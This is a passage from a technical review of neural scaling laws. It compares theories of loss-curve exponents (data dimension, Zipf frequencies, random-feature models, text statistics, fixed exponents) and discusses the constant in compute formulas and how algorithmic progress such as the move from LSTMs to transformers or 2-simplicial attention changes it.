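Targets like this could still affect a curve fitted to text. Suppose one token in a thousand came from a secure pseudorandom generator and was equally likely to be any of 50,257 tokens. These tokens would add about 0.011 nats to the average loss. This loss counts as reducible, because a predictor with unlimited compute could remove almost all of it by finding the seeds. But no feasible training run would lower it, so a fitted curve would include it in the floor E, and the rest of the text would determine the fitted exponent.

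## Models that derive the observed power laws

Parity and pseudorandom text don't produce power laws, but measured loss curves stay close to power laws over many orders of magnitude. Some explanations trace the exponent to the data, such as the number of variables underlying it or how often rare items appear. Others trace it to the network and how it trains. Each derives the exponent for a particular model or learning algorithm, and none proves that every algorithm needs as much compute.

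### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, replace the number of inputs in the grid argument for smooth targets with the intrinsic dimension d. They assume that a trained network maps its inputs onto a d-dimensional surface and fits the target there with about N linear pieces. Each piece covers a region about N^(−1/d) wide, and a linear fit to a smooth target is off by about the square of this width. The squared error therefore falls as N^(−4/d).

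The parameter exponent α is then 4/d. It is the same for cross-entropy, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two nearly equal distributions grows as the square of their difference. If D examples cover the surface evenly, the gaps between them shrink as D^(−1/d), and the same argument gives a data exponent β of 4/d. The compute exponent p = 1/α + 1/β would then be d/2.

A target with extra structure can be easier to fit, so the error can fall faster than the exponent 4/d implies. The theory therefore gives an upper bound on the number of parameters a network needs, not a lower bound. It also suggests why the power law holds over such a wide range of model sizes. With d = 20, halving the width of the regions takes about a million times as many parameters, so even a modest gain in resolution spans many model sizes.

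Sharma and Kaplan first tested the theory on artificial targets. They generated each target with a random "teacher" network that used between 2 and 19 inputs, then trained "student" networks of different sizes to imitate it on unlimited data. To measure d, they compared each data point's distances to its nearest neighbors in the student's last hidden layer. In d dimensions, the second-nearest neighbor is more than twice as far away as the nearest for a fraction 2^(−d) of the points. The measured d was very close to 4/α throughout.

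Another experiment used a target that was the sum of two functions, one of three inputs and one of six. The data had about nine dimensions, but the exponent matched that of the six-input function alone, as expected if the student networks learn the two functions separately. Results from a simple classifier for small photographs also agreed with the theory, although overfitting made the exponent less certain.

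For language, the theory gives only a very loose bound. Kaplan and colleagues' α of 0.076 corresponds to d = 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 dimensions in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. With d = 90, halving the error could take up to 2^22.5, or about 6 million, times as many parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, which subtracts the floor, gives 7.7 times as many, corresponding to a d of about 12. The measured dimension is also uncertain, because the method is less reliable above about 20 dimensions and the tokens of a single passage gave a dimension of only about 7.

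In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Liao proved a related bound for transformers. If the target is Lipschitz on a d-dimensional surface, the transformer that best fits D noiseless examples has a squared error of at most about D^(−2/(d+2)), up to logarithmic factors. They then trained 125-million-parameter language models on web text, database code and machine-written children's stories (TinyStories). The measured data exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, within 0.02 of the predictions.

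In their formula, exponents of 0.10 and 0.15 correspond to 18 and about 11 dimensions, far fewer than Sharma and Kaplan measured in GPT-2. The two teams used different estimators and sampled tokens differently, and the dimension of text seems to depend heavily on the method of measurement, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best fit, so it doesn't give the compute required.

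### A test with a known dimension

Particle physics provides targets whose dimension is known in advance. Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, trained networks to predict squared amplitudes, which determine how likely a particle collision is to have a given outcome. Each of the n outgoing particles has three components of momentum, and conservation of energy and momentum removes four degrees of freedom, so

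d = 3n − 4

The targets come from calculations with almost no noise, so the floor is close to zero and uncertainty about it hardly affects the exponents.

For one process, which produces a top quark, a top antiquark and a Higgs boson, d is 5 and the theory predicts exponents of at least 0.8. The measured data exponent was between 1.7 and 1.9. With a million parameters and the largest data set, the squared error fell as compute to the power −2.08, so halving it took about 1.4 times the compute, compared with 2.4 times for an exponent of 0.8.

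Across eleven processes, the exponents generally fell as the number of outgoing particles rose, as the theory predicts. The exceptions were processes with two outgoing particles, where d is 2 and the exponents were below the predicted minimum of 2. Bahl and colleagues suggest that the cause is sharp features in these amplitudes, which linear pieces fit poorly. The bound depends on the target being smooth at the scale of the pieces, and the dimension alone doesn't guarantee that.

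Treating the bound as an estimate can greatly overstate the amount of data needed. For a process with four outgoing particles, the theory gives a minimum exponent of 0.5, but the measured data exponent was 0.94. Bahl and colleagues correctly predicted from two small training runs that an error of 10^(−3) would take 17,000 examples. Extrapolating from one of those runs with an exponent of 0.5, they would have predicted 560,000.

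### Power laws in the data

Another group of explanations starts from the frequencies of different items in the data. In ordinary text, a word's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Marcus Hutter studies a learner that memorizes the label of every item it sees and makes an error on every new item. Suppose the item of rank i has a frequency proportional to i^(−z), with z > 1:

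1. After n examples, the learner has probably seen the items with frequencies above 1/n, which are those with ranks up to about n^(1/z).
2. Adding up the frequencies of the remaining items gives an error of about n^(−(1−1/z)).

Halving the error takes four times as many examples when z = 2 and about 2,000 times as many when z = 1.1, where the exponent is only 0.09.

Other distributions give different curves. With m equally common items, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−n/m). If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n, so a power law in the error doesn't require one in the data. Hutter considers an exponent of 1 less interesting because most measured exponents are much smaller.

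A learner that generalizes can have a very different exponent. If the items are whole numbers labeled even or odd, a learner that considers parity as a possible rule needs only a few examples. But if the labels are independent coin flips, no learner can do better than guessing on unseen items, so every method needs about as many examples as memorization does. The power law therefore limits other methods only to the extent that the labels have no pattern to exploit.

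### A solvable model of compute

Hutter's model describes how error depends on data. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) derives exponents for compute from a linear model. Each input has many coordinates, and coordinate j has typical size j^(−a). The target is a sum of the coordinates, with weight j^(−b) on coordinate j. The model receives N random mixtures of the coordinates and learns one weight for each mixture by stochastic gradient descent, using every example once.

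The squared error is a sum of up to four terms. One falls with training time and another with model size. A third depends on both, because the random mixing spreads important coordinates over many features, and the fourth comes from gradient noise. For a given compute budget, the best model size depends on which terms are largest, so the plane of a and b divides into four main phases, some with subphases. The table shows three of them for a = 0.7.

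| Target exponent b | Main limit on progress | Formula for p | p | Compute to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Model size | (2a + 1)/(2a + 2b − 1) | 2.4 | 5.3 times |
| 0.6 | Mixing of features | 2(a + b)/(2a + 2b − 1) | 1.6 | 3.1 times |
| 1.0 | Gradient noise and mixing | 4a/(4a − 1) | 1.6 | 2.9 times |

Simulations agreed well with the theory. At a = b = 0.7, for example, the error fell as compute to the power −0.648, compared with a predicted −0.643. But in some cases the measured exponents were still changing at the largest sizes that one GPU could train in a day. Paquette and colleagues take this as a warning that exponents fitted to real networks may not have settled either.

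In the last row, p no longer depends on b. Gradient noise is slowing training, so a simpler target doesn't lower the exponent. Paquette and colleagues note that another algorithm could change the exponent in the phases where this noise matters, and Ramani and Jain later changed exponents in a similar model by changing the optimizer. A learner with access to the original v coordinates could do much better. It could generally find all the weights from v noiseless examples by solving linear equations, which takes about v³ operations. Apart from rounding, the error is then zero, so for a fixed v the compute stops growing as ε shrinks.

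### Exponents from the statistics of text

Applying these models to language requires knowing which power laws in text matter. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, use two. The first is how much a longer context helps. The entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens approaches its limit as n^(−γ). The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, which they describe by n^(−λ). The argument has three steps:

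1. With D training tokens, sampling noise in the measured correlations is about D^(−1/2).
2. The model can use tokens at a distance n only if their correlation is stronger than the noise. The longest useful context is therefore about D^(1/(2λ)) tokens.
3. If the model quickly learns to use all the context within this range, the remaining excess loss comes from the missing context. It falls as the useful context length to the power −γ, or

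ε ∝ D^(−γ/(2λ))

| Text | γ | λ | Predicted data exponent | Data to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | about 42 times |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | about 140 times |

Cagnetta and colleagues tested these predictions on transformers trained on different amounts of each text, with models large enough that data was the main limit. The predicted and measured exponents agreed within their uncertainties over most of the range. The theory also correctly predicted how to rescale the loss curves for different context lengths so that they nearly coincided. This is a more demanding test than matching a single slope, because the rescaling depends on γ and λ separately.

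The prediction has no parameters fitted to the learning curve, but measuring γ still requires a trained model. There are too many possible contexts to estimate the entropy by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of their best models. Other kinds of model gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The experiments reached useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and it's unclear whether the argument holds for models that use thousands.

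On TinyStories, the predicted exponent is 0.185, whereas Havrilla and Liao measured 0.15 or less and explained it by dimension. The experiments used different models and fitting ranges, so the difference doesn't settle which theory is right. Still, two theories with different inputs can each match their own measurements on the same dataset.

Cagnetta and colleagues write that their result seems to indicate a fundamental limit for language models, but they also note that convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, can learn simple artificial languages faster than the theory predicts. This gives a reason to doubt that the limit applies to every method. The argument assumes that a model must detect the correlation between two tokens before it can use them, and a learner with prior information about the language's structure may not have to.

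### Fixed exponents for language models

Liu and Gore offer a very different explanation, in which the exponents come from the network and its training rather than from the data. They write the loss as

L = E + c_T/T^(1/3) + c_w/w + c_ℓ/ℓ

where T is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, w is the width of the network and ℓ is the number of layers. Each term has its own mechanism.

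**Training time.** A language model often has to put nearly all its probability on one token. Training approaches such predictions more and more slowly, because the softmax function, which converts the network's outputs into probabilities, makes the gradients shrink as the loss falls. In gradient descent with small steps, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared size of the gradient. If the reducible loss falls as training time to the power of minus one third, the gradient must be proportional to the square of the reducible loss. Near the bottom of a simple bowl-shaped loss, the gradient is instead proportional to the square root of the reducible loss, and the loss falls exponentially.

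**Width.** A language model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. Two random directions in w dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/w, which is the same power of w as in the formula.

**Depth.** Liu and Gore argue that most layers do similar work and that their errors partly cancel, as in an average of ℓ independent estimates. The squared error of such an average falls as 1/ℓ.

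The number of parameters, N, is about 12w²ℓ. For a given N, the loss is lowest when w and ℓ are in a fixed ratio, so each grows as N^(1/3), and the two terms together fall as N^(−1/3). Training once through the data makes T roughly proportional to D, so the data exponent is also one third. The excess loss then falls as C^(−1/6), so p is 6. Different data or architectures would change only the coefficients, and therefore the constant c.

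The evidence is strongest for training time. When Liu and Gore let the exponent on training time vary for four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The evidence for width and depth is weaker, because they fitted two coefficients and a floor to only six Pythia models. The formula also fits the Chinchilla runs well, and those cover more shapes. The Farseer models keep width and depth in proportion, so they can't be used to test the width and depth terms separately.

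These fits set the exponents in advance and let the coefficients and floor vary. A good fit shows that the data are compatible with an exponent of one third, but other exponents may fit too. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla runs separately at each model size and got data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.41.

The exponents also depend on the mechanisms. If the layers instead acted as small steps of one smooth process, the depth term in Liu and Gore's analysis would be ℓ^(−3). The best networks would then be wider for their depth, the parameter exponent would be 3/7, and p would fall from 6 to about 5.3. A different optimizer might also lower p. If the gradient shrinks as the square of the loss, steps of constant length would in principle make the loss fall as 1/T, although noise and overshooting could prevent this. The earlier one-layer experiments with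 seven optimizers suggest that this gain is hard to get.

### Random walks without power laws

Barkeshli and colleagues directly test whether power laws in the loss require power laws in the data by training transformers on random walks on a graph. Their main graph connects pairs of points at random. All its points have a similar number of links, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially. The transformers' losses still followed power laws. Power laws fit the losses with about 7 times less squared error than the best exponential curves as model size varied, and 24 times less as the amount of data varied.

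A smaller graph that also had no power laws, with about 1,000 points and 5,000 links, gave a parameter exponent of 0.67 instead of 1.03. The exponent evidently depends on the size of the problem as well as the type of data.

Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data gradually more like language. They began with text in which each token depended only on the one before, with frequencies measured from educational web pages. Next they used text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and finally the web text itself. The table shows the results for two-layer transformers, with p calculated from the additive formula.

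| Training text | Estimated floor (nats per token) | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token depends on the previous one | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 2.9 |
| Generated by a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 4.0 |
| Generated by a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 4.2 |
| Web text | 3.18 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 4 |

The parameter exponent falls by about half as the text becomes more like natural language, while the data exponent changes much less. Halving the excess loss takes about 7 times the compute for the simplest text and about 16 times for web text. These experiments measure the exponents rather than deriving them, so they don't identify what causes the power law. The counting method described earlier shows that these exponents don't limit other methods.

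### Changing the data or the network

The explanations make different predictions about what happens to the exponent when something changes.

| Explanation | Different data | Different network or training |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension (Sharma and Kaplan) | Exponent changes with d | Little change, unless the network finds a simpler representation |
| Random features (Paquette and colleagues) | Exponent usually changes with a and b | Optimizer can matter where gradient noise is large |
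| Text statistics (Cagnetta and colleagues) | Exponent changes with γ and λ | Same for deep networks that quickly learn to use the available context |
| Fixed exponents (Liu and Gore) | Only the coefficients change | Only the coefficients change while the same mechanisms apply |

In the amplitude experiments, processes with more outgoing particles had smaller exponents, which supports the view that the data matter. The experiments also provide some evidence that architecture matters less. For a process with a Z boson and four gluons, a transformer with physical symmetries built in had a much lower error than a standard network but nearly the same data exponent. These networks minimized squared error and had no softmax output, so the results don't test Liu and Gore's explanation of training time.

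Barkeshli and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with fixed exponents, because the parameter exponent changed when they changed the text. But Liu and Gore expect an exponent of one third only when width and depth grow together, and Barkeshli and colleagues' transformers always had two layers. The simplest text is also much less predictable than natural language, so the softmax argument may not apply to it. Theories based only on data do not easily explain the team's preliminary finding that a different rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates raises the parameter exponent.

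For language, the theories conflict most clearly over the data exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues predict 0.14 to 0.19, while Liu and Gore predict one third. Liu and Gore suggest that the smaller values describe early training, when the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that one third applies later. This could explain the existing measurements, but the two laws can't both hold indefinitely for the same text and models. With enough data, D^(−1/3) falls below D^(−0.185) regardless of the constants multiplying them. One pass over D tokens would then give a lower loss than the data-limited law allows even for models trained fully on those tokens.

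A good test would be to train the same large transformers on two kinds of text with clearly different values of γ/(2λ). TinyStories and WikiText are not ideal, because their predicted exponents differ by only about 1.6 times the combined standard error. If the text determines the exponent, the two loss curves should keep different slopes as the data grow. If Liu and Gore are right, both slopes should approach one third, and only the heights of the curves should differ.

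## The constant in front of the power

Two loss curves with the same slope can differ greatly in height. In the formula for compute, C = c·ε^(−p), the constant c accounts for this difference. If p is 6 and one method has twice the reducible loss of another at every compute budget, it needs 2^6, or 64, times the compute to reach the same error.

Most theorems about network size leave c unspecified and hold only "up to a constant". Mao and Xu define this phrase to mean that the inequality is true for some positive number that doesn't depend on the variable. When the variable is ε, c can't depend on ε, but it can depend on the number of inputs, the target and the method.

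### Constants in theorems about networks

Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth*, proved a theorem with every constant written out. Suppose the target has d inputs between 0 and 1, and its output never changes by more than the distance between two inputs. For any whole numbers w and ℓ, some ReLU network has a largest error of at most

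131·√d·(w²ℓ²·log₃(w + 2))^(−1/d)

The network has 11ℓ + 18 + 2d hidden layers. Its width is 3^(d+3) times the larger of w + 2 and d·⌊w^(1/d)⌋, so it is at least d·3^(d+3).

The rate is optimal up to a constant in width and in depth separately. But with ten inputs, even the narrowest network in the theorem is about 16 million units wide. At w = ℓ = 1, the theorem guarantees only that the error is below about 414. The target's values differ by at most √10, so a network that always outputs the midpoint of their range has an error of at most 1.6. To guarantee an error below 1.6, the network with 16 million units per layer needs more than a trillion layers. Halving the guaranteed error again takes 32 times as many layers each time.

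The factor 3^(d+3) comes from measuring the largest error. The construction approximates a step function, but a ReLU network is continuous, so it has errors in thin strips between the steps. To control the largest error, the proof combines three shifted copies of the network along each axis, or 3^d in all. If the error is averaged instead, the strips can be made thin enough to ignore. The factor is then 16, and the minimum width for ten inputs is 160.

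A better construction might need a smaller network. Some dependence on dimension is unavoidable, however, as Geuchen and Voigtlaender (2023), in *Optimal approximation using complex-valued neural networks*, showed for networks whose inputs and weights are complex numbers. Their targets have n complex inputs and k derivatives, none larger than 1. A network with one hidden layer can reach a largest error of ε with about

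m = (1/γ)·ε^(−2n/k)

units, where γ depends on n and k but not on ε. They proved that γ can't be larger than 16·2^(−n). With n = 100 and k = 200, the exponent is 1, so halving ε only doubles m. But 1/γ is at least 8 × 10^28, so the guarantee requires an impossibly large network at any useful ε.

They also proved a limit for real inputs that covers every method whose parameters depend continuously on the target. With s inputs between −1 and 1, a method with 2^s − 1 parameters has an error of at least 1 on some target, even if the target has infinitely many derivatives and none is larger than 1. Always answering zero would be just as accurate. The reason is easiest to see with functions that are linear in each input separately, such as x₁x₂ − x₃:

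1. Such a function has one coefficient for each subset of the inputs, or 2^s in total.
2. On this range of inputs, its derivatives are never larger than its own largest value, so every such function with a largest value of 1 is in the class.
3. The method has one parameter fewer than there are coefficients. As in the proof with a grid of bumps, some function f with a largest value of 1 therefore gets the same parameters as −f, and the approximation misses one of them by at least 1.

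In the classical rate ε^(−d/r), the exponent shrinks toward zero as the number of derivatives r grows. For very smooth targets, almost all of the curse of dimensionality is therefore in the constant.

### A constant that depends on the target

Coveney and Succi give an example from ordinary simulation. A computer can estimate the slope of a function f at x from two nearby values, as (f(x + h) − f(x − h))/(2h). The relative error is about (h/l)², where l is the shortest distance over which f changes substantially. With N grid points across a domain of length L, the spacing h is L/N, and

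ε = (L/l)²·N^(−2)

For a smooth wave about as wide as the domain, L/l is about 1, and reaching an error of 0.01 percent takes about 100 points. For a sharp front a thousandth as wide, reaching the same error takes about 100,000 points. In both cases, halving the error takes 1.4 times as many points.

The gap is much larger for a simulation of diffusion in three dimensions. Coveney and Succi estimate that its compute grows as N^5, since a finer grid also requires more time steps. Expressing N in terms of the error makes compute proportional to (L/l)^5·ε^(−5/2), so the sharp front takes 10^15 times as much compute as the smooth wave to reach the same error. A grid that is fine only near the front would need far less compute, so the constant depends on the method as well as the target.

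### A lower bound with an unknown constant

If we don't know c, a lower bound of c·ε^(−p) tells us nothing about the compute needed at a particular error. Suppose we care only about errors of 0.001 or more. Every method uses at least one operation, so every method satisfies

C(ε) ≥ 10^(−60)·ε^(−20)

because the right-hand side is never more than 1 in this range. Even bisection, whose steps grow only as log(1/ε), satisfies it. The same trick works for any p, by setting c to 0.001^p. Over a limited range of errors, "compute is at least c·ε^(−p) for some c > 0" is therefore true of every problem and every p. It becomes informative only if the same c works for arbitrarily small ε, or if someone supplies a value of c.

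Some proofs give a value for the constant c. For example, the zigzag argument for Lipschitz functions of one variable shows that an error of 0.01 requires at least 99 bits. But no theorem gives a useful value of c for the compute needed to predict human text.

### A crossover outside the useful range

Suppose one method takes a·ε^(−p) operations and another takes b·ε^(−q), with p larger than q. The second method is cheaper once ε is small enough, but if its constant b is larger than a, it is more expensive until ε falls to

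ε = (a/b)^(1/(p−q))

If the exponents are close, this crossover can be at an error that nobody needs to reach.

With G points in d dimensions, the error of Coveney and Succi's grid method falls as G^(−2/d), against G^(−1/2) for Monte Carlo simulation. By the exponents alone, Monte Carlo is better above four dimensions. But consider the average of

f(x) = exp((x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅)/10)

with each of the five inputs between 0 and 1. Evaluating f at the center of every cell of a grid gives a relative error of about 0.0021·G^(−2/5). Evaluating it at random points typically gives about 0.065·G^(−1/2). The table shows how many points each method needs, ignoring the rounding to a whole number of grid points per axis.

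| Relative error | Grid (exponent 2.5) | Random points (exponent 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−4) | 2,000 | 420,000 |
| 10^(−6) | 2 × 10^8 | 4 × 10^9 |
| 10^(−8) | 2 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^13 |
| 10^(−10) | 2 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 |

The grid has the worse exponent but needs fewer points until the error falls to about 2 × 10^(−9), where both methods need nearly 10^15 points. The grid's constant is small because f is almost a straight line in each input, and the grid method is exact for straight lines.

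### Algorithmic progress as a falling constant

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord cites Epoch AI's estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year. This lowers c in the formula for compute by the same factor. With p = 6, a year of this progress divides the error at fixed compute by 3^(1/6), a reduction of about 17 percent.

Ord argues that this leaves the scaling as poor as before, because only "the constant out the front" has changed. He is right about any single year, since with p = 6 the next halving of the error still takes 64 times the compute, whatever c is. But the cuts compound if they continue. After four years, c would be 81 times smaller and the error at fixed compute would be about half its original value. After ten years, c would be 59,000 times smaller and the error 84 percent lower.

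Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, derives a similar result for a developer with the same physical budget every year, counting all the compute accumulated so far. If efficiency doubles β times a year, the reducible loss after t years, as a share of its starting value, is

(1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β·ln 2))^(−1/p)

A threefold yearly gain in efficiency corresponds to β = 1.58. With p = 6, the loss then falls by 84 percent in ten years, compared with 33 percent from accumulated compute alone. With the less favorable exponent in Lu's example, where p is about 16, the loss falls by 50 percent with the efficiency gain and 14 percent without it.

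Small improvements to the loss curve are enough to produce large changes in c. If Liu and Gore are right that the exponents are fixed, the loss above the floor is c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3), and their formulas give

c = 384·(c_N·c_D)³

Lowering both coefficients by 10 percent would then cut the compute for a given loss by 47 percent.

Each such cut also shows that the earlier value of c did not give a lower bound on compute. If c could keep falling by a factor of 3 forever at every error, no positive c would give a valid bound. It probably approaches some limit above zero, but past progress doesn't show what that limit is.

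### Gains that grow with scale

Researchers commonly assume that progress changes only c. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) calls this the conventional wisdom about architecture changes. It notes that Muon, a newer optimizer, can use compute 40 percent more efficiently across scales than the standard AdamW. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted scaling laws to historical models and found that changes in the exponents contributed negligibly to progress.

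But a small change in p would be hard to detect. If a new method lowers p from 6 to 5.5, its advantage grows by a factor of only 1.4 each time the error halves, and each halving takes more than 40 times the compute. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) reports that fitting each optimizer separately is unreliable, and that results are more stable when all optimizers share the same exponents and differ only in how efficiently they use parameters and data. The shared fit is useful for planning, but it assumes that p is the same for every optimizer.

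Measurements of Muon's advantage also conflict. Ramani and Jain, whose simplified model suggests that optimizers can change the exponent, cite one study in which the advantage over AdamW stayed at about 1.4-fold in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In another study, the advantage shrank from 1.4-fold in small models to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found a much larger effect of scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They compared transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) of up to 20.5 million parameters. LSTMs are an older design that reads text one token at a time. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each family, subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats from the loss, and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

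The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. If both curves are power laws, a gap that grows this quickly means their exponents differ by about 4. Someone who had taken the LSTM curve as the least possible compute would have been wrong about the exponent p as well as the constant c.

Later changes to the transformer had almost no effect on the exponent. Replacing four components of a modern transformer with older versions gave a nearly parallel curve. Most individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. In a small-scale test, the changes from the LSTM to the modern transformer together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although the product of the separate reductions was 21.7. Multiplying published gains can therefore overstate how far c has fallen.

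Gundlach and colleagues also calculated the effect of dividing compute between model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, rather than as Kaplan and colleagues had. This gain grows at large scales too, but not as a simple change of exponent. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated the following gains over LSTMs:

| Source of the gain | Reduction in compute |
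|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Changes that save the same factor at every scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The direction of the result is more convincing than its size, because the total depends on extending the curves across several orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction gives a total between 485 and 35,860. The LSTMs might also scale better with more tuning, since researchers have spent far less effort on scaling them.

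If these gains depend on scale, the estimate of a threefold cut each year doesn't apply to a developer whose compute stays fixed. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20. That is a factor of about 1.35 a year, which with p = 6 lowers the error by 5 percent a year instead of 17. The measured rate also depends on the baseline architecture. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

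This weakens the reply to Ord, because some of the apparent fall in c may come from using more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the LSTM comparison as conclusive evidence against describing progress with a single multiplier. That seems too strong a conclusion from experiments on such small models. The paper also raises the possibility that researchers found algorithms suited to large scales because they were scaling up. With fixed compute, they might have put more effort into algorithms that work well at small scales.

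### 2-simplicial attention

Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Simplex*, claim a better exponent from a change within the transformer itself. Standard attention gives a score to each pair of tokens, by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. 2-simplicial attention uses three lists and gives a score to each triple of tokens:

score(i, j, k) = (q_i1·k_j1·k′_k1 + q_i2·k_j2·k′_k2 + …)/√d

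Here q_i is the list for the token gathering information, k_j and k′_k are the lists for two other tokens, and d is the length of each list. Scoring every triple in a text of n tokens would take about n³ operations. Roy and colleagues therefore limit each token to windows of 512 and 32 tokens for the other two positions, and they put the new attention in every fourth layer.

They trained three pairs of mixture-of-experts models with 1, 2 and 3.5 billion active parameters, all on the same number of tokens. They measured the loss on the answers to four benchmarks: GSM8K, MBPP (programming problems), and MMLU and its harder version MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). The table shows how much the new attention changed the loss at each size, and the fitted exponents for the number of active parameters.

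| Benchmark | 1 billion | 2 billion | 3.5 billion | Standard exponent | 2-simplicial exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.8% | −1.5% | −2.3% | 0.142 | 0.168 |
| MMLU | +0.2% | −1.2% | −1.1% | 0.126 | 0.136 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.0% | −0.7% | −2.2% | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| MBPP | +0.9% | −1.0% | −0.5% | 0.172 | 0.184 |

The fitted exponents are 7 to 20 percent higher with 2-simplicial attention. If the difference on MMLU-Pro held at larger sizes, halving the loss would take about 600 times as many active parameters instead of 2,200 times. The method showed no gain at 1 billion parameters, which is also what we would expect if it had a better exponent and a worse constant.

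But three sizes are very few for estimating an exponent. If the exponent is better, the advantage should keep growing with size, yet on MMLU and MBPP it was smaller at 3.5 billion parameters than at 2 billion. Roy and colleagues also left out the loss that remains however large the model is, on the grounds that it is small. Including it makes other explanations possible. With N in billions of active parameters, these two formulas match all six GSM8K losses to within half a percent:

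- Standard attention: 0.20 + 0.128/N^0.39
- 2-simplicial attention: 0.18 + 0.150/N^0.39

Both have the same exponent and differ only in their constants. The remaining loss can differ because it includes the error from training on a limited number of tokens, which the new attention may use more efficiently.

The comparison also holds tokens fixed rather than compute. With the chosen windows, a 2-simplicial layer does about as many attention operations as a standard layer reading 48,000 tokens, so it takes more compute than a standard layer on shorter texts. Roy and colleagues present the method as a way to get more from limited data and say their implementation is far from ready for production. Even if the parameter exponent improved, these experiments don't measure the exponent for compute.
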